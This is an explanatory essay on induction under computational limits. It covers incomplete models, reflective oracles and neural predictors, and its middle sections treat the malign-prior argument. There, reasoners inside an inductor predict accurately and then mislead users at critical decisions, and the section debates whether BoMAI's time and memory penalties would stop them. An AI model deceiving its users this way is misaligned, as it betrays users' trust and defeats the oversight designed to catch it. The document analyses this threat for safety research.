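| | Odds for the rule after 100 pairs | Forecast for even bits | Forecast for odd bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule must predict every bit | 1 to 10^23 | 90% | 90% |
| Rule may stay silent | 380 to 1 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A regret bound holds for each rule on the bits it predicts. With a starting weight of 1%, the copying rule limits the total loss on even bits to log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, however long the data run. The inductor has to run only the rule and the rival, not the process behind the odd bits, and the bound holds whatever that process is.

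A class of complete programs could also solve this example if it contained a program that used the rule for even bits and the rival for odd ones. But the class would need such a program for every useful combination of rules and rivals, and each would have to fit within the limits on length and time.

### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Some laws don't predict every bit, so Kosoy defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over the entire sequence. Convex means that the set contains every blend of its members. The copying rule is the set of all distributions in which each even bit is certain to match the odd bit before it. This set contains one distribution for every way the odd bits might behave, without specifying which is more likely.

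Other sets restrict only one feature of an observation. If each observation is a number from 0 to 3, a model might specify that the next one is odd without specifying whether it is 1 or 3. If there are three possible readings, a model might require only that each has a probability of at least 10%. This is true of any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

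Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster obeys all the true ones in the long run. If the real source belongs to one of the sets, the forecasts approach that set with probability 1. This holds even if the source is adversarial and its behavior depends on the forecasts, as long as it stays within the set. The theorem also covers longer-range forecasts. For the copying rule, for example, the forecaster becomes confident about the pair 50 places later as well as the next one.

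The method comes from logical induction. Each model has gamblers who place bets that are profitable if the model is true. For the copying rule, a gambler buys a bet that the next even bit will match. If the forecaster's probability is 80%, the bet costs 80 cents and pays a dollar, so the gambler gains 20 cents. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. The copying rule gambler's gains can stay limited only if the price approaches a dollar.

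A fixed-point theorem shows that such probabilities exist, but it gives no fast way to find them. Kosoy does not analyze how much computation finding them takes. The forecaster still needs more computation than its hypotheses, but the true law can take far less computation than the universe it describes.

Kosoy and Appel later developed the idea into infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory they set out in online essays from 2020. An agent with a set of distributions can't calculate a single expected payoff, so it chooses the action whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. Suppose someone offers it even-money bets on our sequence. Under the copying rule, a bet on an odd bit could lose every time, so the agent declines, whereas an ordinary Bayesian who gave the odd bits 50% would be indifferent. A bet on an even bit, placed after the odd bit has appeared, is certain to win. Because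 the agent judges each bet by its worst case, it may refuse bets that are in fact good if its laws rule out little.

### Putting the inductor into its own class

Solomonoff's mixture could learn the copying rule another way if its class contained a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the mixture's own predictions on odd bits. This hypothesis would do as well as the mixture on the odd bits, so any advantage it had would come from the even bits. The regret bound would therefore limit the mixture's total loss on the even bits.

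However, the hypothesis has to run the inductor, and an inductor normally takes more computation than the hypotheses in its class are allowed. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains why adding an ordinary oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, doesn't help. A strong enough oracle would make the predictor computable, but the class would then grow to include programs that use the oracle, and the best predictor for this larger class can't be computed even with the oracle.

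A reflective oracle avoids this. It answers whether the probability that a program T will print a 1 next is greater than p, even if T consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. A program could be designed to contradict the oracle by querying whether its own probability of printing a 1 exceeds one half and then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

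With such an oracle, an optimal mixture over all the programs that use it belongs to its own class. Kusum shows that it learns partial rules by exactly the trick above. If the rule's description and a fixed constant come to 200 bits, the total loss on the even bits is at most 200 bits. The theorem extends to rules that give a range for the probability of the next bit. Write d_t for the distance between the forecast at step t and the permitted range. Then

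2 · (expected sum of d_t² over all steps) ≤ (length of the rule + constant) · ln 2

If the right-hand side is 200 bits, then on average the forecast will be more than 10 percentage points outside the range at most about 6,900 times. The inductor is also calibrated on every sequence, in a slightly stronger sense than a logical inductor is. For example, if it gives enough bits a forecast between 70% and 80%, the proportion of 1s among those bits ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. This is possible because the inductor receives each bit before predicting the next.

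Researchers developed reflective oracles for a problem in which two agents playing a repeated game each learn to predict the other and choose the best reply. The standard theorems imply that the agents will learn to play well if each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition called a grain of truth. But the other's strategy includes an inductor as powerful as their own, and an ordinary class of strategies excludes such an inductor. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem in 2016 with a class of strategies that use a reflective oracle. This class contains the best replies to its own members.

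In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for programs that print symbols from any finite alphabet. "Limit-computable" means a computer can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can calculate in advance how long this will take. In the proof, the answers at stage k are multiples of 2^(−k), and all later stages together change an answer by less than 2^(−k).

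*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies related ideas to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each agent starts from a Solomonoff prior and predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it has to resolve uncertainty about itself. It can also reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, and a group of such agents can form mutually consistent predictions of one another. According to the paper, this allows forms of cooperation that agents that treat themselves as separate from the world can't achieve.

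A universe that merely takes too long to compute is a different problem. In principle, a program could query the oracle for the next output of the universe's simulation and get it in a single step, but someone would have to compute the oracle's answer, which, without a shortcut, takes at least as long as running the simulation. Kusum's bounds count errors and description length, not running time. Reflective oracles show that an inductor can consistently have hypotheses about inductors like itself, but they don't reduce the computation needed to run any hypothesis.

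### Believing a theory without being able to run it

When a law about the next observation is simple, a time-limited mixture of complete programs can often predict the way someone who believes the law would, by combining the law with a rough guess about everything else. A harder case is a quantum computer that is supposed to find a prime factor of a 600-digit number N. A physicist with a laptop can't predict what the machine will print, but may be confident that the output will divide N, which the laptop can check quickly once the output is printed.

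If factoring is hard for ordinary computers, no fast complete program can assign such a high probability to the machine succeeding. Such a program gives a probability to each next bit, so we can use it to generate possible outputs. If it gave a probability of one half to the output dividing N, about half of the outputs we generated would divide N, and we would have factored N on an ordinary computer. So every fast complete program must assign almost no probability to success, even if the machine has factored a thousand numbers correctly. The program can check the factor once it has appeared, but this doesn't change the fact that its forecast was wrong.

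The claim that the output will divide N is easy to state as an incomplete model. Kusum proves a version of the theorem for this kind of rule, which bounds the probability that the next m bits will pass a test, with an error bound roughly m times larger. However, the forecasts of Kusum's inductor also fit together into a single distribution, so they too would reveal the factor. This is possible for an inductor with a reflective oracle, but no fast inductor can make forecasts that both fit together and satisfy the rule. The same obstacle applies to Kosoy's forecaster if we want to run it on a laptop.

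A logical inductor can avoid this problem because its prices on a given day don't have to be perfectly consistent with each other. It can assign a probability near 1 to the claim that the output divides N while its probabilities for the individual digits remain uninformative. In this respect, its beliefs are closer to the physicist's than those of any fast mixture of complete programs are.

Induction with partial hypotheses also favors general theories, as a learned prior would. With sleeping experts, a law that covers ten subjects can gain weight on all ten, while a rule about one subject gains weight only on that subject. Kusum's bound has a similar effect, because it includes the length of a general law only once.

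It is less clear when such an inductor believes a law. Kusum constructs an optimal predictor whose probabilities encode every hypothesis in the class, true or false. The predictor stores them in its forecasts for special histories, each a run of 1s followed by a 0. If a hypothesis gives some event a probability of 90%, the forecast at the corresponding history is 1/3 + 0.9/3, or about 63%. This encoding changes at most one forecast along any actual sequence, so the hypotheses have almost no influence on the predictor's expectations. A law that gains weight as a sleeping expert does affect the forecasts, so it comes closer to being a belief.

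A partial hypothesis doesn't give an inductor the confidence in the quantum computer that the physicist got from a theory. Suppose an inductor's version of quantum mechanics makes a prediction whenever the calculation fits within the time limit and none otherwise. It may be right about every hydrogen atom but make no prediction about a machine with 1,000 error-free quantum bits. To predict that the machine will work, the inductor needs a second rule, that the output will divide N. It can learn this rule from machines that already work. Before anyone has built one, it has to derive the rule from the equations, and of the frameworks described here, only logical induction explains how confidence in such a consequence should grow before the derivation is complete.

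## Whether a learned reasoner could be trusted

An inductor that puts most of its weight on a reasoning program will predict whatever that program predicts. If the program contains an agent with goals, the agent may predict accurately for years to gain influence over whoever uses the predictions, then give a false forecast when someone is about to act on it. Such a program is called a malign hypothesis. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that malign hypotheses could come to control the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture. Whether a time limit would prevent this or make it worse is disputed.

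### The malign-prior argument

The argument starts from how few bits can describe a world. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the Game of Life as an example, allowing 6 bytes for the rules in a favorable programming language, 8 for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Since these are guesses, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with agents in it. By the time an inductor advised on an important decision, it might have seen a million bytes of data.

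Some of the agents may discover that their laws of physics are simple. They could infer that a short program computes their world and outputs part of it, and that anyone who uses Solomonoff's mixture gives weight to that output. Agents who want influence in other universes then have a reason to control the part of their world that the program outputs. They fill it with good predictions of the user's data, and change the predictions once the user relies on them.

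These agents can also concentrate on the users who matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the mixture that gives the agents much weight, and that about one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits, over a program that doesn't select in this way.

Xu argues that a program can predict well and later deceive even if the plan to deceive isn't written into it. The program describes a world, and the plan follows from the goals of the agents who evolve there. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well.

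Michael Cohen, the designer of BoMAI, had a different doubt, which was that the agents can't observe which part of their world the program reads. If the reading rule consists of 80 instructions, each with three equally likely forms, there are 3^80 possible rules. Specifying the right one takes about 127 bits, and being more intelligent doesn't improve the agents' odds of guessing it. Christiano answered that the agents could influence many possible rules at once, for example by writing their message in clumps of matter the size of stars. He added that an honest program has a similar problem, because the rule for reading one particular camera on earth is also very complicated.

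### What a time penalty does to simulated agents

Xu's estimates don't account for running time. In the online discussion of BoMAI, Cohen argued that a time penalty would work against the agents. Suppose they predict a person's behavior with some fast method, algorithm A. Algorithm B, the entire malign hypothesis, simulates the agents, who decide to run A until they see a chance to deceive. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and a time penalty favors A. Cohen was 97% confident that running A inside another program would at least double its running time, and 75% confident that simulating the evolution of life would slow it down enormously.

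How much this helps depends on the penalty. Let A be the heuristic from the earlier example, which takes 10^9 steps, and suppose simulating the agents' world takes 10^40 steps.

| Extra penalty for B | Length + log time | Cut-off at 10^15 steps | One bit per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only doubles | 1 bit | none | 1,000 bits |
| B also simulates the agents' world | 103 bits | excluded | about 10^34 bits |

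Under Levin's logarithmic rule, a shorter program can easily make up 103 bits. Wei Dai pointed out that B may well be shorter, because its program only has to describe a world whose inhabitants will invent A, rather than contain A itself. The heuristic is 5,000 bits long, so if the agents' world and the reading rule take 1,000 bits, B saves 4,000 bits and ranks far above A. Cohen's comparison therefore works against evolved agents only under a cut-off or a steep penalty.

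A time limit low enough for people to use would completely exclude programs that have to simulate a civilization before making a prediction, because they would never finish on our computers. A user in a universe with far more computing power might not have this protection.

### Whether the agents could predict their user

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised two objections that rely on speed. The first is about how the agents would learn what to predict. Nobody can run Solomonoff's full mixture, so the agents have to influence some computable procedure that resembles it. If they simulate a user who runs this procedure, the simulated procedure has to run many programs, including the one that contains the agents. That program contains another simulation of the user, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so by the time the simulation reached the moment when the user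 reads the agents' output, that moment would already be in the agents' past.

The second objection is that any procedure worth using would favor fast programs. A program that simulates a universe to make one prediction is very slow, so a practical prior would give it little weight. The agents could influence the full mixture, which nobody can use, but not the faster priors that people might use. nostalgebraist concludes that the malign-prior argument needs a gap between the computing power required to use a prior and that required to understand it well enough to control it. Such a gap might exist, but nostalgebraist had not seen anyone show that it does.

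A reader replied that such gaps are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can often guess which signs of competence the officials will look for, and can exploit them without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist doubted that a rough understanding would be enough. If the agents approximate the user, and the user in their approximation approximates the agents, the errors might grow at each level until the result has little to do with the real user. The reader answered that chess programs can play well even if they treat the moves furthest ahead as random.

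Another reader thought that the agents' message might be noise. If the agents choose it after seeing a forecast of it, the forecast has to be consistent with their reaction, as with a reflective oracle, and sometimes only a random forecast is consistent. In other cases, the consistency requirement provides a lot of information about the message. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, finding those two supplies 99 of the 100 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a mathematical model that would show which case applies.

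Christiano thinks simulating the users would probably take too much computation, so in his account the agents don't rely on exact simulation but study the users in a scientific project lasting billions of years. This avoids the problem of nested simulations, but under a time penalty the whole project counts towards the program's running time.

The reader who gave the example of the experts also argued that good induction doesn't always favor fast computation, because physicists accept theories that take extremely long to run. Physicists do accept such theories, but when they need a number, they use a fast approximation, and a time-limited inductor has to do the same.

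### When the penalty is mild enough to admit physics

Dai's main argument is that a time penalty can be larger for the honest hypothesis than for the malign one. The real world is quantum, and simulating it exactly on a classical machine seems to take exponential time. The agents' world could be a simple classical one, such as the Game of Life, which a classical machine can simulate quickly.

Suppose that simulating the true physics of the operator's room takes 2^300 steps, or about 10^90. For the inductor to use this simulation after a reasonable amount of data, the penalty has to be mild. To keep it to 1,000 bits, for example, the inductor can add at most one bit per 10^87 steps. At that rate, the 10^40 steps of the agents' world add only about 10^(−47) bits. B's extra running time no longer makes any difference, and the ranking of A and B depends on length alone.

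Cohen, whose design then penalized running time, replied that the designers could start with a severe penalty and relax it gradually. If the penalty were too severe, the agent would be useless but not dangerous. Dai answered that the designers would have to know where the dangerous range began, and they couldn't safely find out by trial and error.

Dai also noticed that evidence would eventually outweigh even a severe penalty. The design penalized each world-model only once, for the number of steps it could use in an episode, while evidence for the more accurate models kept accumulating. The agent would therefore move to slower and more accurate models as data arrived, and might reach a malign one on the way.

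Cohen then suggested keeping a severe penalty but excluding the fastest models. The agent would have to use models that took at least s steps per episode, and s would rise by a small factor each episode until the agent performed as well as a human. If malign models always take longer than their honest counterparts by at least a constant factor, the agent should reach the honest model first, and s could stop there. Cohen said he still had to think this through. The constant factor is the same slowdown that Dai doubted would matter, but here it only has to be larger than the factor by which s rises each episode.

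### Reasoners that need no simulated world

A cut-off excludes the slow evolution of life, but a program can specify an agent without simulating its evolution. Dai expected that under a moderate penalty the leading program would be an agent specified directly in the inductor's own programming language. It would need more bits than a simple world that produces agents, but it could start making predictions at once.

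Cohen described the alternatives as a scale. At one end is a short program that simulates a world and takes very long to run. A directly specified agent is longer and faster, and building the prediction methods into it makes it longer and faster still. At the other end, only algorithm A and an instruction to deceive remain, which together are longer than A alone. Christiano objected that building in only the innermost part of one loop would save almost all of the extra running time. The agent could still work out the rest of A, so its program could stay much shorter than one that specified A in full. Cohen thought neither end of the scale was a threat and asked for a specific inner loop that would make a point in between dangerous. Christiano didn't name one and turned to what he called a more basic confusion.

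Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how such a reasoner might deceive without simulating any aliens. In its scenario, people ask an inductor to predict what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Elsewhere in the universe, aliens have built many Earth-like planets, which Taylor calls zoos, and control what the people in sealed rooms there write. An inductor that estimates where such data usually come from might conclude that it is probably in a zoo, and predict the message the aliens chose.

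Taylor doubts that a time penalty would remove this hypothesis, even though it involves a whole universe around one room, because a program can reason about the probability of being in a zoo without simulating one. The program might contain the laws of physics and a general method for drawing conclusions from them, similar to a logical inductor, and could be both short and fast.

One reader objected that the program would still have to know what the aliens wanted the person to write, and asked how it could find out without simulating them. Taylor's argument doesn't answer this objection. An abstract reasoner might conclude that aliens would probably interfere and still not know what message to expect. But the objection doesn't apply to a reasoner with its own goals, since it can choose the false prediction itself.

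According to Taylor, Christiano thinks that a neural network without weight sharing, which never uses the same learned number in two places, is probably safe from this problem. Each step of its calculation needs its own numbers, and training has to set each of them correctly, so long running times are penalized very heavily. The heuristic takes 1,000 steps per bit of data, so a network of this kind might need a few thousand numbers to carry it out. A reasoner that ran for 10^12 steps before each prediction would need at least 10^12 numbers. But the same penalty also excludes honest reasoners, and without them the network can't work out new approximations from a theory.

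### What Cohen's theorem guarantees

Cohen once estimated a one in five chance that agents of this kind would dominate an early version of BoMAI. Christiano had found a flaw in that version, which was that it penalized a world-model for the steps it took during an episode but not for the steps needed to construct the model beforehand.

If physics takes 10^15 steps per episode and each step adds a little over a thousandth of a bit to its penalty, the total penalty is more than 10^12 bits. A program could avoid almost all of this by computing the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, without penalty, and building a model that only looks them up. The program needs only a few extra bits to specify N, which can still be enormous. Christiano concluded that the time penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes exceeded any number that a program of 10^12 bits could compute.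 Agents could also use the unpenalized computation.

Cohen called one in five "very high" for practical purposes and conceded the point. He didn't go higher partly because BoMAI follows only its single most probable world-model, so agents spread over many programs can't combine their weight. He thought that in a full mixture, agents with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight could take over the world. Christiano didn't see how following one model would help, since for most simple laws of physics the most probable model might itself contain agents.

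The published version penalizes memory use during an episode instead of time. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room during that episode. They prove that the probability that the agent will eventually use only benign models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. The proof assumes that any non-benign model that will predict accurately forever needs more memory than the true model. As evidence that larger systems take more memory to model, they found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning programs. They present this only as a proof of concept.

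The theorem puts no limit on when the last bad episode will happen. Christiano made this point about the early version, whose theorem had the same form. He noted that the agents could cause trouble any finite number of times. Each false prediction would reduce their program's weight, so they would eventually have to stop, provided that nothing disastrous happened first. Dai asked whether there was a bound on how long this would take, and Cohen didn't have one. Even a bound on the number of bad episodes would not be very reassuring if a single one could be disastrous.

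The theorem has a more basic problem for a time-limited inductor, because its proof needs the true environment to be in the class and a time limit may exclude it. The assumption about memory doesn't cover a program that plans to deceive, since such a program does not predict accurately forever. The proof rules that program out because the true environment never makes a mistake, and so overtakes any program that keeps making false predictions. If the true environment is missing, the remaining honest programs also make mistakes and may not overtake the deceptive one.

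### How much better than the inductor a reasoner could be

A reader of nostalgebraist's essay offered a general answer to the malign-prior argument. If an inductor made the best use of its computation, agents inside it could not predict better than its other hypotheses, and so could not gain an advantage. The reader added that the algorithms people build seldom meet this standard.

The further an inductor falls short, the more deception it would tolerate. Suppose the heuristic is the best honest program within the time limit and loses 2,000 bits for every million bits of data, while a goal-directed reasoner in the same class loses only 1,000. The reasoner loses about 20 bits each time it deliberately gives the actual outcome a probability of one in a million. Its 1,000-bit lead would let it do this 50 times in every million predictions without falling behind the heuristic, and it could save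 the false predictions for the decisions that mattered most.

If an honest program predicts just as well as the reasoner, the reasoner's first such lie cuts its odds relative to that program by a factor of about a million, and it cannot recover them. The lie also does less harm, because the mixture includes the honest program's forecast. An inductor that followed only its single best hypothesis could still be deceived once.

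The dispute depends on whether the inductor, with the honest programs it can hold, is much less efficient than the best reasoner that fits within its limits. The brute-force inductor of the earlier sections is extremely inefficient, since it takes 10^30 times as many steps as any program inside it may use. A reasoner could do much better, but that reasoner could be honest. Cohen contends that a program that does science is shorter than one that does science and then deceives, which would put the honest reasoner ahead. Christiano expects the shortest capable reasoners to have goals already, so that deceiving takes no extra bits. In the example, a lead of a thousandth of a bit per prediction was enough to make up for 50 lies in a million predictions, and nobody knows how to calculate whether goal-directed reasoners would have such a lead under a given time limit.

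## What trained predictors have been found to learn

Nobody can run a brute-force inductor over 10^30 programs to check whether it would learn a theory, a set of approximations or a reasoner. Neural networks are the closest systems that people can train and examine. They predict a wide range of data with limited computation, and Christiano applies his argument about learned priors to them too. Experiments on networks are evidence about inductors only to the extent that the two are similar.

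### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein et al., 2024) trained networks on the output of a time-limited universal machine called BrainPhoque. Its seven instructions move a pointer along 200 memory cells, change the number under the pointer, jump to another part of the program, or print one of 17 symbols. A generator wrote programs at random and stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. The networks received only the printed symbols and assigned probabilities to the next one. After each batch of sequences, the training method, gradient descent, slightly changed the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the log loss.

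The three-program machine from the first section shows why this should lead to Solomonoff's predictions. Coin tosses produce program B four times as often as program C, so four in five of the sampled sequences that begin 0101 continue with a 0. Giving 0 a probability of 4/5 therefore minimizes the average log loss, and the mixture gives it the same probability. A network that minimized its log loss would match the mixture's predictions without listing the programs.

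The first test used variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over such sources. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched that method's predictions. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, came very close. The transformers imitated the mixture only at about the lengths they had trained on, and they failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, where the LSTMs did best.

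Nobody can compute the exact mixture for the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead took the program that had generated each sequence, removed its redundant instructions and calculated its prior probability. By the regret bound, the ideal mixture loses at most −log2 of that probability. Every network lost less than this on average, although none had seen the programs. However, the bound is loose. If it is 30 bits and the ideal mixture would lose only 12, a network that loses 25 is below the bound but still far from ideal.

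The transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

The experiment provides little evidence about sources that take too long to compute, because the step limit removed them from the training data. Program C, which needs a million steps per bit, would never have printed anything, and a network trained on the remaining sources would have predicted a 0 after 0101 with certainty. Those sources needed little computation. Even a network with only a million parameters does about two million operations per symbol, compared with 1,000 steps for an entire program. But a program's steps must run in sequence, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to carry them out, so some programs may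 have had too many sequential steps for the network to reproduce exactly.

Later work has mostly been about whether such data are useful for training. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random numbers through randomly chosen computations and trained networks on the results before giving them any real data. The networks then learned real data faster and generalized better. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also uses programs for a minimal universal machine, but gives each one random input, so a single program can represent a random process. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in a review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, that training on sufficiently diverse sequences teaches a network to do Bayesian inference about whatever sequence it is given.

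*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) connects this training with learned priors. In its account, an ideal version of the networks would keep a prior over priors, with one candidate for each way of distributing probability over programs. This ideal is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's mixture.

### Where the analogy with an inductor breaks down

An inductor tests every program separately. Gradient descent improves one network by small changes, so it finds a method of prediction only if a series of small improvements leads there. An extreme case is predicting the output of a cryptographic generator with a secret 1,000-bit key. A network that had 999 bits of the key right would still predict no better than chance, so gradient descent would have nothing to guide it to the last bit. A brute-force inductor would eventually try the right key, but only after an enormous amount of computation.

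The inductor also keeps weight on every program that fits the data, however odd, and can switch to one of them when the others mispredict. The error bound relies on these retained programs, and a network has no counterpart to them.

A trained network is a single set of parameters, not a posterior, which is the set of weights an inductor gives its hypotheses after seeing the data. The network's predictions can match those of a posterior, as they did for the Markov sources, but it contains no list of hypotheses and their weights that we could inspect. Matching predictions also don't establish which method produced them. In a discussion of *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, an online essay about language models, a skeptical commenter pointed out that even a very stupid method, such as guessing at random until something fits, would produce results that roughly resemble Solomonoff's.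 On this view, the resemblance mainly shows that the network can express many kinds of computation.

The analogy is closer in other respects. A network's fixed amount of computation per symbol works much like a time cut-off. Grau-Moya and colleagues also cite evidence that untrained networks are biased towards simple functions, which may partly serve as the penalty on program length.

Even a network that comes very close to the mixture can lose most of the mixture's guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, suppose that a predictor's total log loss, averaged over data drawn from the mixture, exceeds the mixture's own by at most η bits. For a source with weight w, they prove that the predictor's expected squared errors add up to at most about

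1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

If w is 2^(−30) and η is 0.001 bits, the ideal mixture's squared errors add up to at most 21, while the bound for the approximation is about 1.2 million.

The proof that such errors can occur uses an opening sequence that one source always produces and that is otherwise very rare. Suppose the mixture gives this sequence a probability of one in a billion. Replacing the next million predictions with coin tosses then raises the average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, because the altered predictions are almost never used. But if that source is the true one, all of them are used, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error. Li and Teng show that for infinitely many computable sources the errors can reach the size of the bound, up to a constant factor.

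The extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, is only of the order of η. But a small average error guarantees almost nothing about the error on a single source with a long description, as is also the case for Kosoy and Appel's optimal predictors.

If no source becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the extra error compared with the ideal mixture, averaged over the new mix of sources, is at most of the order of log2 C + C·η. This bound is still small when η is a thousandth of a bit and C is 100. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training data for tasks that are important but rare. By the same reasoning, a network is much more likely to predict well with a theory of the world if the situations that require the theory were reasonably common in training.

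### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict well also learns the law behind the data. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

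They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on small new tasks. In 100 artificial tasks, the right answer depended only on the quantities in Newton's theory, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on those quantities would apply what it learned to other orbits in a similar state. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

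The next test concerned gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fit its predictions. They repeated the search for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and distance did not appear in three of the five. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

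That comparison was somewhat generous. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but it does affect the force on the planet, so the orbits alone gave the network little information about the mass, which it needed. This can't explain why distance was missing, since the orbits do reveal distance.

Similar tests with the board game Othello suggest what the network might have learned instead. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The networks had kept the information needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest. Networks that organized their knowledge more closely around the board also learned new tasks about it better.

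The orbit result fits the view that a limited predictor would learn a patchwork of fast approximations, but the network's failure to learn Newton's law has to come from how it was built and trained, not from a time limit. The law is short, and calculating one planet's orbit takes little work for a network that does about 200 million operations per prediction. A program based on the law might take 10,000 bits. A patchwork that lost a thousandth of a bit more per prediction would lose about 20 million more bits over the 20 billion tokens (recorded symbols) of training data. A time-limited inductor would therefore have moved its weight to the law, or to something equally accurate.

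### Changing the training

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighboring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never fully learned their order. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained network's representation of its symbol had an R² of only about 0.86. Without an accurate spatial map, the network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

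Liu's group instead trained a network on continuous coordinates for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the network to recover from such errors. It then predicted better than networks that used bins, but it still had not learned Newton's law.

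The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. Newton's law determines acceleration, so for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that is given only two positions must therefore compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues checked what each network represented by testing whether various quantities could be read from its internal activity with a simple linear function.

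| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

With 100 positions, the network instead represented the planet's orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did before Newton. It also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. So the researchers got the network to represent the force only by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

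An inductor might well have given Kepler's rules more weight than Newton's law too. In both studies the planets didn't pull on one another, so their orbits were ellipses, and Kepler's rules predict those as accurately as Newton's law does. They also give a position at any later date directly, whereas a simulation based on Newton's law advances in small steps, so a time penalty, if it had any effect, would favor Kepler's rules. Newton's law also covers tides and falling stones, but that advantage couldn't show up in data that contained only orbits.

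The new result is also a different kind of evidence, because Vafa's group tested how a network learned new tasks, while Liu's looked for force inside one. A network could represent the force and still fail to use it on a new task. Liu and colleagues note that their method finds only quantities that researchers already know to look for, and that the network never outputs a law. They speculate that a predictor needs the underlying mechanism to predict well in situations unlike any in its training, such as the breakwater in the earlier harbor example, but they offer this as a hope for future systems. The limit that led the network to represent the force was also on how much of the past it received as input, not on its running time.

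### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

Running time comes back in with epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it for a random source of data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of any outcome, and also draw samples, within T steps, let P* be the one that minimizes

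length(P) + the expected value of −log2 P(X)

The epiplexity is the length of P*, which measures the structure in the data. The time-bounded entropy is the expected log loss of P*, which measures what still looks random. P* is the winner of the ranking under a time cut-off, and these two quantities are the two parts of its penalty. For the million bits from an instrument, treated as a source that always gives the same data, the heuristic wins under a limit of 10^15 steps, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the entropy is 2,000 bits. Under a limit of 10^40 steps, the world simulation wins, so the epiplexity is 1,000 bits and the entropy is 0.

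These measures differ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, on pseudorandom data. For example, a cryptographic generator can stretch a random 1,000-bit secret into a million bits. A program of about 2,000 bits, including the secret, can print that output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 2,000 bits.

| Measure | Approximate value in bits |
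|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | at most 2,000 |
| Levin complexity | at most 2,030 |
| Time-bounded entropy | nearly 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

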